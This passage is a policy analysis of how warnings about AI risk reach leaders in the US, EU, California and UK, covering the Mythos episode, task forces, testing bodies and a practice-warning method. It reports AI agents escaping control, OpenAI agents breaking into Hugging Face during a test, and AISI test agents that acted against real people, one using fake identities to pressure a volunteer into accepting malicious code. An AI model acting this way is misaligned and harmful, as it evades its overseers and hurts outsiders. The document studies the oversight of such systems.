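He reportedly did so at the urging of David Sacks, his AI and cryptocurrency czar until earlier in the year. Sacks now co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and said he was speaking for people in the industry. According to Frazier, Sacks told the president that the order was unnecessary because AI companies were already cooperating with the government before releasing models, and that it might slow American innovation when the United States was only narrowly ahead of China.

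To support his claim about cooperation, Sacks could point to agreements that let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test leading companies' models. However, Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* cites one unnamed person who said that CAISI announced new testing agreements and was then told to take the announcement down, while the White House was working out its order. If that is right, Trump was hearing that voluntary testing made an order unnecessary while his officials were making that testing harder for the public to see.

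Bessent and Cairncross had no advance notice of the withdrawal, so they could not answer Sacks, as the staff secretary's usual procedure would have allowed. Sacks's objections deserved a hearing under that procedure, and only the president could settle the question of China. But an objection raised on the day of the signing leaves no time to ask how many days a test would take or how many companies had really agreed to one. White House staff usually worry about people bypassing the process to push an idea forward, but Sacks seems to have bypassed it to stop an order.

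### June: the signed order

The setback lasted only weeks. In early June Trump signed a revised order that kept the idea of testing models before release but made it voluntary, an approach that Wiles had reportedly favoured. Developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before the public got it. The order gave agencies short deadlines:

| Deadline | Task | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
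| 2 July | Plan to prioritise the cyber defence of federal systems | Department of Homeland Security |
| 2 July | "Clearinghouse" to find software flaws and get them fixed | Treasury, with industry |
| 1 August | Classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities | Treasury, National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
| 1 August | Voluntary framework for access before release | The same three agencies |

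The director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and defends military networks, decides which models are capable enough for the framework to cover. The order did not mention CAISI, although CAISI already had agreements with the developers and a mandate to lead evaluations of hacking and biological risks. The order required only consultation with CAISI's parent institute on the benchmark and the framework.

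The Treasury's prominent role shows how much the warning's sponsor influenced the response. It also narrowed the response. The order is about software flaws, so staff who find a dangerous biological capability in a model have no obvious place to report it.

Within about two weeks of the signing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went outside the new arrangements and imposed export controls on Anthropic, a measure that neither the order nor a companion memorandum on national security had mentioned. The controls led Anthropic to take down two models, Mythos and Fable. According to Axios, Amazon took concerns about safety at Anthropic to Bessent during the dispute, although he does not oversee AI testing. After April, people worried about AI evidently knew that he would listen. A known sponsor can become an informal channel in this way, but a sender without Amazon's standing might not be able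 to reach a Treasury secretary.

### The testing centre goes quiet

Meanwhile, officials hired a new CAISI director in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months without giving a reason (Collins, 2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*). The head of CAISI's parent institute has since also served as acting director.

The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that in August members of Congress began to ask why. Nobody has said publicly who made the decision. The instruction Axios's source described was about an announcement of agreements, so it doesn't establish that the White House also ordered the test reports to stop. Such an order is a plausible explanation,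 but so is a shortage of money and staff. The centre is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and many of its staff had left.

Whatever the cause, the end of publication closed one route for the warnings. A published test result can reach a senator, a bank's security team or a rival laboratory without going through the White House. When results go unpublished, those people depend on what officials choose to tell them. Outsiders also struggled to learn how the voluntary testing worked. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that Cairncross's office declined to give key documents to a non-profit, the Protect Democracy Project, despite a September agreement that followed a lawsuit.

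### September and October: a divided administration and a task force

In late September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump invited the heads of AI companies to the White House. They signed a voluntary accord that he called "morally binding". He asked them for "tremendous self-policing", and his administration has not said how it will check on them.

Early in October Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred term for AI. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge and also made him AI czar. Clayton, a lawyer who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, had taken the intelligence post on 3 August, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026). He had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent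 'Overregulation'* (2026) described preventing excessive regulation as one of the group's aims, which signaled to members that the president feared too much regulation more than too little.

The administration had split into two camps by then. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reported that Bessent and Wiles had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews of new models. Sacks and Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense, were wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition. Michael became one of the task force's four leaders, responsible for building its system for companies to report breaches. Bessent, who had carried the April warning, was not among the leaders of the task force, which would advise on what to do next.

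The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). If the 120 days run from that date, they end on 12 February 2027. The members commissioned a report from the president's science council on three kinds of risk: cyber security and critical infrastructure, biology and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited second-hand in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

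The testing centre, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), was also moving closer to the president. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarised a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. An unnamed White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. An unnamed Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage the centre, which made the change sound less like a takeover.

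### November and December: new gatekeepers

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. Their account is consistent with the October report but adds that the reporting would be informal. Critics feared that the White House might soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump might bring the centre more prominence and money.

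A tester who reports directly to the White House bypasses several managers in the Commerce Department, each of whom might have shortened the message or left out the doubts. But an informal report leaves little record, so if someone ignores a finding, a later inquiry may be unable to establish that it was ever sent. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

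Eleven days later, news broke that Cairncross, one of the two officials the testers were supposed to report to, was leaving. Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, cited two unnamed sources who said that he didn't want to serve another two years and was leaving early so that the Senate could confirm a successor before Democrats took control in January. They described his departure as amicable. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, reported that Stephen Miller had pushed for it, arguing that Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. Miller, one of Trump's longest-serving aides, had by then replaced Wiles as chief of staff. Cairncross may well have decided to leave after learning that Miller wanted him out.

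Early reports named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as acting cyber director. By 24 November, Sabin (2026) was reporting in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* that Trump would nominate Davies for the permanent job and that Clayton would fill it until the Senate confirmed her. A senior official told Sabin that Clayton's work already overlapped with cyber security. A former cyber official said that constant turnover had left the country with "no cyber leadership team in place".

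Clayton now oversees the President's Daily Brief, the AI task force and the cyber office, so three of the main routes by which an AI warning could reach Trump pass through him. If he misjudges a warning, all three could fail together. His background is in law and financial regulation.

Wiles's departure removed a different kind of gatekeeper. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, published in December, called her the "undisputed AI wrangler" of the previous eight months, who had organised the many departments and agencies working on AI. That period began in April, when Bessent brought her his worry about the banks. Wiles had taken on the role because of one warning, and no order established the role, so nobody automatically inherited it. Several people who understood the subject had also left. Cairncross's head of policy, Thomas Lind, left in June and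 joined OpenAI in October.

On 3 December the task force's leaders and the heads of AI companies set deadlines for four central goals of the September accord, including the end of the month for hiring outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The accord remains non-binding, so a company that misses a deadline may face criticism but no legal penalty under it.

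### Why the Mythos warning landed

Scientists and company heads had warned about catastrophic risks from AI for years, and a 2023 statement on extinction risk had more famous signatories than anything Bessent could show the president. The Mythos warning differed from that statement in at least three ways.

The Mythos warning described something that already existed. Leaders have to take a forecast of future AI danger on trust, but officials could ask Anthropic what Mythos had done and ask a bank whether its software was vulnerable. The warning also had a sponsor in the Cabinet, Bessent, who was the kind of senior insider the FORESIGHT project found leaders listen to most. Lastly, banks were at risk, which gave a powerful department a reason to take responsibility for the problem and brought in chief executives who had their own access to politicians.

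One case cannot show which of these mattered most. Trump asked for the accord in the autumn, after incidents in which AI systems had slipped out of their makers' control, not after the earlier forecasts that this might happen. This suggests that a concrete event can help prompt leaders to act even when no single department is affected. But by September the administration had people and procedures for AI that hadn't existed in March, so the incidents reached officials who were ready for them.

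A feasible remedy probably helped too. Finding and repairing software flaws costs little, offends nobody in the industry and can start in a month. Leaders find it easier to believe in a danger when they are already willing to do what it requires.

The warning may still have been inaccurate in some respects. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that the leading AI companies had good reasons to raise alarms and also "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities". Saying that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises it. Horowitz concluded that the government needed its own capacity to evaluate models, which CAISI was supposed to provide.

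### The administration's case

In his interview with Curi, Scott Kupor, a task force leader who runs the government's personnel office, gave the main argument of officials who resisted stronger measures. He said the worst thing the government could do would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and build rules on it that later had unintended effects. AI abilities have changed so much within a single year that a law listing today's dangerous capabilities might well be out of date before it was first enforced. This is a good argument against detailed statutes but a weaker one for leaving tests voluntary, because officials can update a test every month.

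Kupor also said that everyone in the administration agreed "we need to win". If China is close behind, a delay that protects Americans from one danger might expose them to another, since a Chinese company could release an equally capable model without any checks. This argument is stronger for longer delays. A review of up to 30 days would use up a small part of a lead of several months, whereas a long licensing process could use up all of it. Sacks's reported objection in May doesn't seem to have included an estimate of the delay.

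Kupor and other officials expect the companies' own legal duties to provide much of the enforcement. If an outside auditor tells a company's board that a model is unsafe, and the company then assures investors that the model is safe, its directors could face lawsuits under securities law. That gives boards a strong reason to read the audit. The threat of lawsuits is weaker when the harm would fall mostly on people who own no shares, such as patients in a hospital whose computers a criminal has locked.

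Officials have a national security reason for secrecy, since a detailed report on how a model broke into a power company's network would help anyone who wanted to repeat the attack. The National Security Agency also has some of the government's deepest technical expertise in hacking, but OpenAI and others in industry argued that a civilian agency should evaluate models instead. The government could keep its methods classified and still publish a one-page finding, explain how the voluntary framework operates, and disclose which models it has tested.

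Some cyber security experts had doubts about Mythos, and they may also have been at least partly right. Past alarms about new hacking tools have often faded once defenders fixed their software. But only test results could show whether the doubters or Bessent had the stronger case, and the centre that used to publish such results had stopped.

### What did not travel

By June, OpenAI and Anthropic were both saying that their latest models could be dangerous and that the industry might benefit from slowing or pausing development. That month's order covered AI that helps people attack computers, but it didn't address a slowdown or AI that acts against the wishes of the people running it. No sponsor had raised the warning about such AI, and Bessent had little reason to. Sacks had also warned the president against a slowdown, the most discussed remedy.

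The companion memorandum did mention control. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists "controllable" among the qualities that AI systems should have when soldiers and intelligence officers use them. But the requirement covers systems that the government has already put into service. OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in July during a test, before anyone had deployed them. The memorandum also doesn't specify whom an engineer at a company should tell if a model resists its overseers.

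The task force's request for advice on "model control and accountability" was the first sign that this part of the warning had reached a formal agenda. The wording is broad enough that the report could cover systems that hide what they are doing from their developers, or which company should pay when a customer's AI agent makes a mistake. Only the first problem might cause harm too large to compensate for.

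The president's science council will make that choice. When Horizon wrote its guide in June, Sacks was the council's co-chair, and the investor Marc Andreessen and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were members. They know the industry well, and the administration's sceptics would find it hard to dismiss a report they endorsed. They also have money or reputations invested in fast development. Clayton could ask the council to attach any member's dissent to the report and to state the probability its writers assign to a serious loss of control within a given number of years. This would bring Clayton closer to the role of neutral custodian in Alexander George's multiple advocacy.

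## Building and testing a channel for AI warnings

The Mythos warning reached President Trump because Scott Bessent happened to take it up. Governments set up formal channels so that warnings don't have to depend on luck. Six of these channels now matter for AI: expert alerts under the EU's AI Act, incident reports under a California law, the UK AI Security Institute's line to ministers, a US system for companies to report breaches, the International AI Safety Report, and a United Nations scientific panel.

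Anyone thinking of using a warning channel should ask who must send a warning and what triggers that duty. They should then ask who receives the warning, how many levels separate that recipient from a head of government, and whether anyone has to reply. It also matters whether the public sees the warning and whether the recipient can dismiss the sender.

### Alerts under the EU's AI Act

The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel. Tech Jacks Solutions dates the panel's formal creation to 16 June 2026. Since 2 August, Article 90 of the AI Act has allowed the panel to send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can do so if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the Act's conditions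 for being treated as a systemic risk.

The panel has no duty to send an alert, and it can issue one only if at least a simple majority of its members vote for it, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). With 60 members, that is 31 votes. If 12 members understand biological weapons and all 12 think a new model would help someone make one, they still have to persuade 19 colleagues who know less about the subject. Grabo found that the people who were right in a crisis were often a scattered minority, and under this rule such a minority cannot issue an alert in the panel's name.

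An alert must name a contact at the company and explain the facts and the panel's reasons, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. The Commission "may" then use its powers, which include demanding documents and testing the model. It must first inform a board of representatives from the member states, and later tell the board what measures it took. But Article 90 doesn't oblige the Commission to answer the panel, publish the alert or do anything about the model. If the public hears nothing, the panel may have seen no cause for alarm, or the Commission may have an alert and still be considering it.

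### Incident reports in California

California's Senate Bill 53, which also protects some AI whistleblowers, requires companies that develop the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to tell law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally, according to the bill's text on CounselStack. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office has to review only the companies' reports.

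The law defines four kinds of incident, and three cover harm that has already happened: a death or injury caused by the theft or alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), a death or injury caused by a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. Only the fourth resembles a warning. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July, so the company's duty to report that break-in under this law would probably depend on the fourth kind.

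Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of how they assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. The summaries can describe a danger before it causes harm, so they may be more useful as warnings than the incident reports.

The public sees very little of this because *SB 53* exempts the reports from the state's public records law. CalMatters (2025) reports that the office will share them with legislators and the governor, possibly after removing what companies call trade secrets. The office must begin issuing annual anonymised reports by 1 January 2027 (Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*), and the first should give outsiders some idea of how much companies have used the channel. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies a more basic weakness, which is that it is unclear what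 a report will lead to. A company that fails to comply faces a civil penalty, but the law doesn't specify what the emergency office should do with a frightening report.

### The British institute's letter

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government and describes itself as a directorate of the science department. Its directors decide which findings deserve a minister's attention. A finding sent through the ordinary civil service route would go to a director general, a permanent secretary and a secretary of state before reaching No.10.

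The institute also has shorter routes to leaders. Henry de Zoete, who runs it, advised Rishi Sunak on AI when Sunak was prime minister. In September 2026 the government made Jade Leung the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to its AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

On Sunday 29 November, the institute's directors wrote directly to the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). In passages quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they wrote that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of AI that improves itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They also wrote that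 current safety techniques had significant limitations.

The next day Burnham gave evidence to a committee of MPs and read out the letter's conclusion that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. He included the directors' caveat, "we believe, though remain highly uncertain". That afternoon's announcement from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), left out the caveat and quoted Burnham as saying "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point". The doubts were lost when his staff wrote a new sentence instead of repeating the letter's. This did little damage because Burnham had also asked the institute to publish the letter, so anyone could compare it with the announcement. Readers of the Iraq dossier could not make a similar comparison in 2002.

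The sentence Burnham read out also includes no probability or date, so its "could" is as open to interpretation as the "serious possibility" that Kent had to explain.

Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. These steps can't be credited to the letter alone. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter was dated. As with the banks and Mythos, a government department also already had a problem of its own. A cyber attack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the previous week, and Burnham told MPs there was evidence that AI had assisted it.

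### The American system and the international reports

Emil Michael is building the White House task force's system for companies to report breaches. The September accord is voluntary, so no law requires companies to use the system. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, reports directly to the president, so warnings have a short route to him. How useful the system is will depend on whether a "breach" includes a model that gets out of a test, as OpenAI's did, or only a break-in at the company, and on whether engineers can use the system against their company's wishes.

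The International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, began after the first AI safety summit in 2023. More than 100 experts contribute, and about 30 countries nominate advisers. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in between because the field was changing too fast for a yearly report. The writers summarise evidence and don't recommend policies. This makes the report easy for governments to accept, but also easy to ignore, because no minister has to respond to it.

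The United Nations General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and write a yearly summary that, by design, makes no recommendations. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, voted against appointing them. These two bodies can give leaders a common set of facts, which helps when a sharper warning arrives by another route, but neither is designed to send such a warning at short notice.

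| Channel | First recipient | Levels from there to a leader | Must anyone reply? | Does the public see it? | Can the recipient remove the sender? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU panel alert | AI Office | Two to the Commission's president, more to a national leader | No | Not necessarily | The Commission selects the panel |
| California incident report | Office of Emergency Services | None to the governor, no fixed route to the US president | No, but the office must review companies' reports | Only in yearly anonymised form | No |
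| UK AI Security Institute | A minister, or the prime minister by letter | None by letter, otherwise at least one | No | If ministers or the institute publish it | Ministers can reorganise the institute |
| US breach reports | The White House task force | None, through Clayton | No legal duty | At the task force's discretion | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Nobody in particular | Depends on the country | No | Yes | Governments can withdraw support |
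| UN panel | Diplomats at the General Assembly | At least two, through a foreign ministry | No | Yes | The Assembly appoints members for fixed terms |

None of the six requires the recipient to answer the sender. The State Department has had to reply to its dissenting diplomats since 1971, so such a requirement can work.

### From a test network to No.10

The best recent case for tracing how a finding reaches leaders is the institute's Zero Energy test, in which an AI model tries to break into a simulated company network, known as a cyber range. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for models to find.

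OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so on all 11 of its completed attempts. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve out of twelve is a strong result, but a model with a 78 per cent success rate would achieve it about once in twenty times. GPT-6.2 Astra's median break-in took 15.4 hours and cost $168. De Zoete wrote on X, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

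AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what the public can do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network had no security team watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

The public record allows a rough timetable of who knew what:

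| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10–13 November | The institute tests a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Mid-November | OpenAI releases the model and rates its cyber capability "Critical" |
| 28 November | Burnham speaks to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| 29 November | The institute's directors write to Burnham |
| 30 November | Burnham addresses MPs, and No.10 publishes the letter |
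| 1 December | The institute publishes the Zero Energy result, and the NCSC publishes its own warning |

The NCSC must have known in advance, since it had helped with the range and its warning came out on the same day. It is unclear from the dates when a minister heard. The No.10 announcement of 30 November doesn't mention the test, although it describes Burnham's conversations with the institute over the preceding days. He had not yet spoken to Sam Altman, whose company had made both models. If the prime minister learned of the result from its publication, that was 18 days after the testing finished and about two weeks after the model, with its safeguards on, became available to any subscriber. OpenAI's "Critical" rating had been public for those two weeks, so an alert aide could have told him the main point without the institute.

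The finding changed as it spread, though less than many warnings do. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) turned a test result into a request for action, and KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours. This gave readers something to do, as Meyer recommends. Constantin's headline gave the time as five hours, which was the fastest run and about a third of the median. Her article includes the median and says the safeguards were off, but a private secretary who read only the headline would have overestimated the attacker's typical speed in the institute's tests.

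Zero Energy also exposes a gap in the other channels. The result would not have counted as an incident in California because nobody had been harmed. Leaders should hear early about a model that can break into a well-defended network, but the only legal duty to send a warning among the six channels applies mostly after harm has occurred.

AISI's *Incident Report* gives a much more precise record of an incident at the institute itself. Its security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all related tests within an hour. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. One had invented fake identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code. That behaviour had started on 25 July, so the alarm came up to three days late. The institute told the software platform GitHub and other affected parties, and planned an outside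 review. The report gives the detection and containment times, but not when, or whether, the institute told a minister. A government that wanted to learn from the episode would need that information too.

### Sending a practice warning

Sending a test warning is the easiest way to find out how long a real one will take to reach leaders and how much of its content will remain when it arrives. Legal texts don't contain this information.

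1. The sender agrees the test with the leader's office and picks a controller who works outside the chain. The controller can stop the test at any time and answers the telephone throughout.
2. The sender writes a realistic warning about a fictitious AI model, marks every page "EXERCISE", and lists in advance the points that must survive.
3. The warning goes up by the normal route. Staff know that a test will come this quarter but not on which day. Each person notes when it arrived and when it left, and keeps a copy of what they passed on.
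4. The final recipient puts the paper away, restates the warning aloud and says what they would do about it. Air traffic controllers use the same trick when they have pilots read back an instruction.
5. Two people who did not write the warning compare the restatement, and each copy on the way, with the original.
6. The controller asks everyone in the chain what they left out or changed, and why, and promises that nobody will be blamed. The answers go into a log.

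Both the marking and the controller are essential in a test. In a drill on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency used a recorded message that included the word "exercise" but also the sentence "This is not a drill." A worker mistook the drill for a real attack and sent the whole state an alert about an incoming missile. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction.

Practice warnings marked "EXERCISE" probably get better treatment than real ones, because staff know someone is watching. Comparing their handling times with those of a few genuine papers from the same month would show how much the marking sped things up. Practice warnings also require no sacrifice from the recipient. A minister who can restate one perfectly may still refuse a real one that would wreck the budget, so a test measures whether leaders hear a warning but gives little evidence of whether they would act on it.

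A single successful test is weak evidence that a channel works. A channel that loses one warning in five will still pass five tests in a row about a third of the time. To be reasonably sure that a channel delivers at least nine warnings in ten, a tester would need about 29 successes in a row, which would take until 2041 at two tests a year. Practice warnings are therefore much better at finding faults than at proving that there are none, because one failure is enough to show where a message got stuck.

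### An invented test with scores

The government laboratory that found Model K could attack a water company wants to know whether its 145-word warning would reach the minister. It changes the model's name, adds the marking and picks six points to score. Each point gets 2 if it arrives intact, 1 if it has become vague and 0 if it is missing or its meaning has changed, for a maximum of 12.

The laboratory sends the text at 9 a.m. on Monday. Its director passes it on at 11 a.m. A director general in the department sends a shortened version to the minister's private office at 4 p.m. on Tuesday. The private office puts half a page in the minister's box at 6 p.m. on Thursday, and the minister reads it at 8 a.m. on Friday. When asked to restate it, the minister says, "There's a low risk that AI could interrupt some water supplies, and they're doing more tests."

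| Point in the original | Laboratory director | Director general | Private office | Minister |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 people without water for more than a week | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| About a 2 per cent chance, range 1 to 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Within 12 months, if the company releases the model | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Four times the chance without the release | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Low confidence does not mean a small danger | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
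| New test by 1 March | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Score out of 12 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Hours spent at this level | 2 | 29 | 50 | 14 |

The warning took 95 hours to reach the minister and arrived with a sixth of its points. A test that only checked for delivery would have recorded a success, because the minister had heard that a warning existed.

The log records the reasons for most of the losses. The director general's team deleted the sentence about confidence because the department's template had no place for it. The private office changed "2 per cent" to "low" because the minister had once complained about decimals, though the figure was a whole number. It also held the paper for two days because nobody had marked it urgent. The laboratory had mentioned the release at the start of a long sentence, so neither office thought it was important.

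These faults can be fixed in an afternoon. The department adds a line to its template, the private office agrees to copy the laboratory's chosen sentence in full, and the laboratory writes a reply date at the top. A month later, the laboratory sends a different practice warning. It takes 31 hours and scores 8, but the confidence statement is still missing, so the laboratory knows which fault to work on next. It should not conclude that the channel is four times as good, because the minister may have had a quieter week.

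### Secrecy and outside checking

Secrecy has the same justification in California as in Washington, which is that details help attackers. Companies will also write more frankly if competitors can't read their reports. But outsiders can't tell an office that receives secret reports and does nothing from one that receives none. Senators in Washington faced the same difficulty after CAISI stopped publishing its test results.

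A government can publish how it handles warnings while keeping their contents secret. A quarterly table could give the number of warnings received, the median time to reach a minister, and how many got an answer, none of which would help an attacker. California's anonymised summaries do this in part, but so few companies make the largest models that readers may guess the names. Officials who worry about this may cut the summaries until they contain nothing useful.

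Publishing whole warnings also has a drawback. Directors who know that their letter will be in the newspapers may hedge more than they would in private, or write for newspaper readers. Burnham decided to publish the institute's letter after the date on it, but the institute will write its next one knowing that the prime minister has already published one.

### One channel or several

A single channel for AI warnings is easy to find and gives its staff practice, but it also lets one person block every warning. Additional channels help only if they do not end at the same gatekeeper. The main channels in Washington now end at Clayton. A route through an ally avoids him. When Burnham raises AI at the G20, a president can hear the British institute's findings from another head of government.

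Multiple channels can also make one incident look like several. A serious incident at an American company might lead to a report to California, another to the EU's AI Office, which the AI Act also requires for the most powerful models, and a voluntary one to the White House. Each would use a different form and definition. A governor, a commissioner and a president's aide who compared notes might mistake these for reports of separate incidents. The company could prevent this by assigning the incident a reference number that day and using it in every report.

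### Closeness and independence

The British institute's closeness to No.10 helped in November, when its directors wrote on a Sunday and the prime minister quoted them the next day. The EU's panel would have needed 31 votes and then had to wait for the AI Office. FORESIGHT found that leaders notice warnings from people they regard as their own, and no voting rule can make them see an outside panel that way.

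The drawback is that ministers can move, merge or shrink a directorate whose findings embarrass them, and its directors know this. The institute also depends on companies. It can switch off a model's safeguards only because it is a "trusted testing partner", in the words of its incident report, and a company that disliked its publications could become less helpful. OpenAI had rated its own model "Critical" before the Zero Energy result came out, so the case doesn't show how the institute would handle a finding that a company disputed.

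Some protection is possible without moving the testers further away. A fixed term for the institute's head would make a dismissal conspicuous. Lord Butler suggested that the Joint Intelligence Committee's chairman be someone in their last post, which would also suit the institute. The institute could also have the right to publish a summary of any warning that a minister has not answered within, say, 21 days. The minister could still reject the warning, but would have to tell the people who sent it.
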